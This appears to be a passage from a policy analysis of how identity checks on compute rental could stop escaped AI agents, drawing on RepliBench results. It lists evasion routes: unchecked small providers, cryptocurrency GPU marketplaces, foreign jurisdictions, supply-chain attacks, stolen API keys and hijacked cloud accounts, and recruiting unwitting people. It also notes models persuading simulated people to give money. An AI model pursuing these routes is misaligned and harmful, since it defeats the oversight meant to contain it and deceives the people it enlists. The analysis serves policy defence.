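An identity check could greatly reduce an escaped agent's chance of success. Suppose the agent has to succeed at all four abilities in RepliBench and has an independent 60 percent chance at each, which gives it an overall chance of 0.6^4, or 13 percent. If ten such agents try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75 percent. If an identity check stops nine out of ten agents that reach it, the chance falls to 1.3 percent for a single agent and 12 percent for ten. These invented numbers illustrate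 why an imperfect check could still be worth having, at least while escapes are rare.

Checks should work particularly well against an AI agent that wants hundreds of chips, for example to train a successor, because it would have no company history and nobody to meet the provider's staff.

An agent that is only trying to keep running needs far less compute. It can look for a provider that doesn't check small customers, and some GPU marketplaces already accept cryptocurrency, which the models in RepliBench handled well. The American remote-access rule would help little, because its customer checks are meant to identify owners in embargoed countries. India's record-keeping rules, which have no minimum size, come closer to what is needed, but an agent could rent compute in another country.

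An AI agent might also use other people's machines. A successful supply-chain attack can let the attacker run its own code on them, so the behaviour that AISI saw in 2026 could become a way around KYC altogether. Most computers couldn't run a large model, and the owner of a hijacked cloud account would probably notice four B200s adding $550 a day to the bill. But an agent that used a hosted model through a stolen key would need only a small server and would be much harder to spot.

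An AI agent could also get around the check by recruiting a person to rent chips for it. In RepliBench, models had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money. The recruit would have genuine identity documents and might believe they were working for an ordinary employer. KYC would at least give the police the name of someone to question, which could deter people who knew they were acting for an AI agent.

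Stopping small agents would therefore require checks on every customer, however few chips they rent. The exemption for small users would protect journalists and dissidents, but it would also let an agent rent the one to four chips it needs to run.
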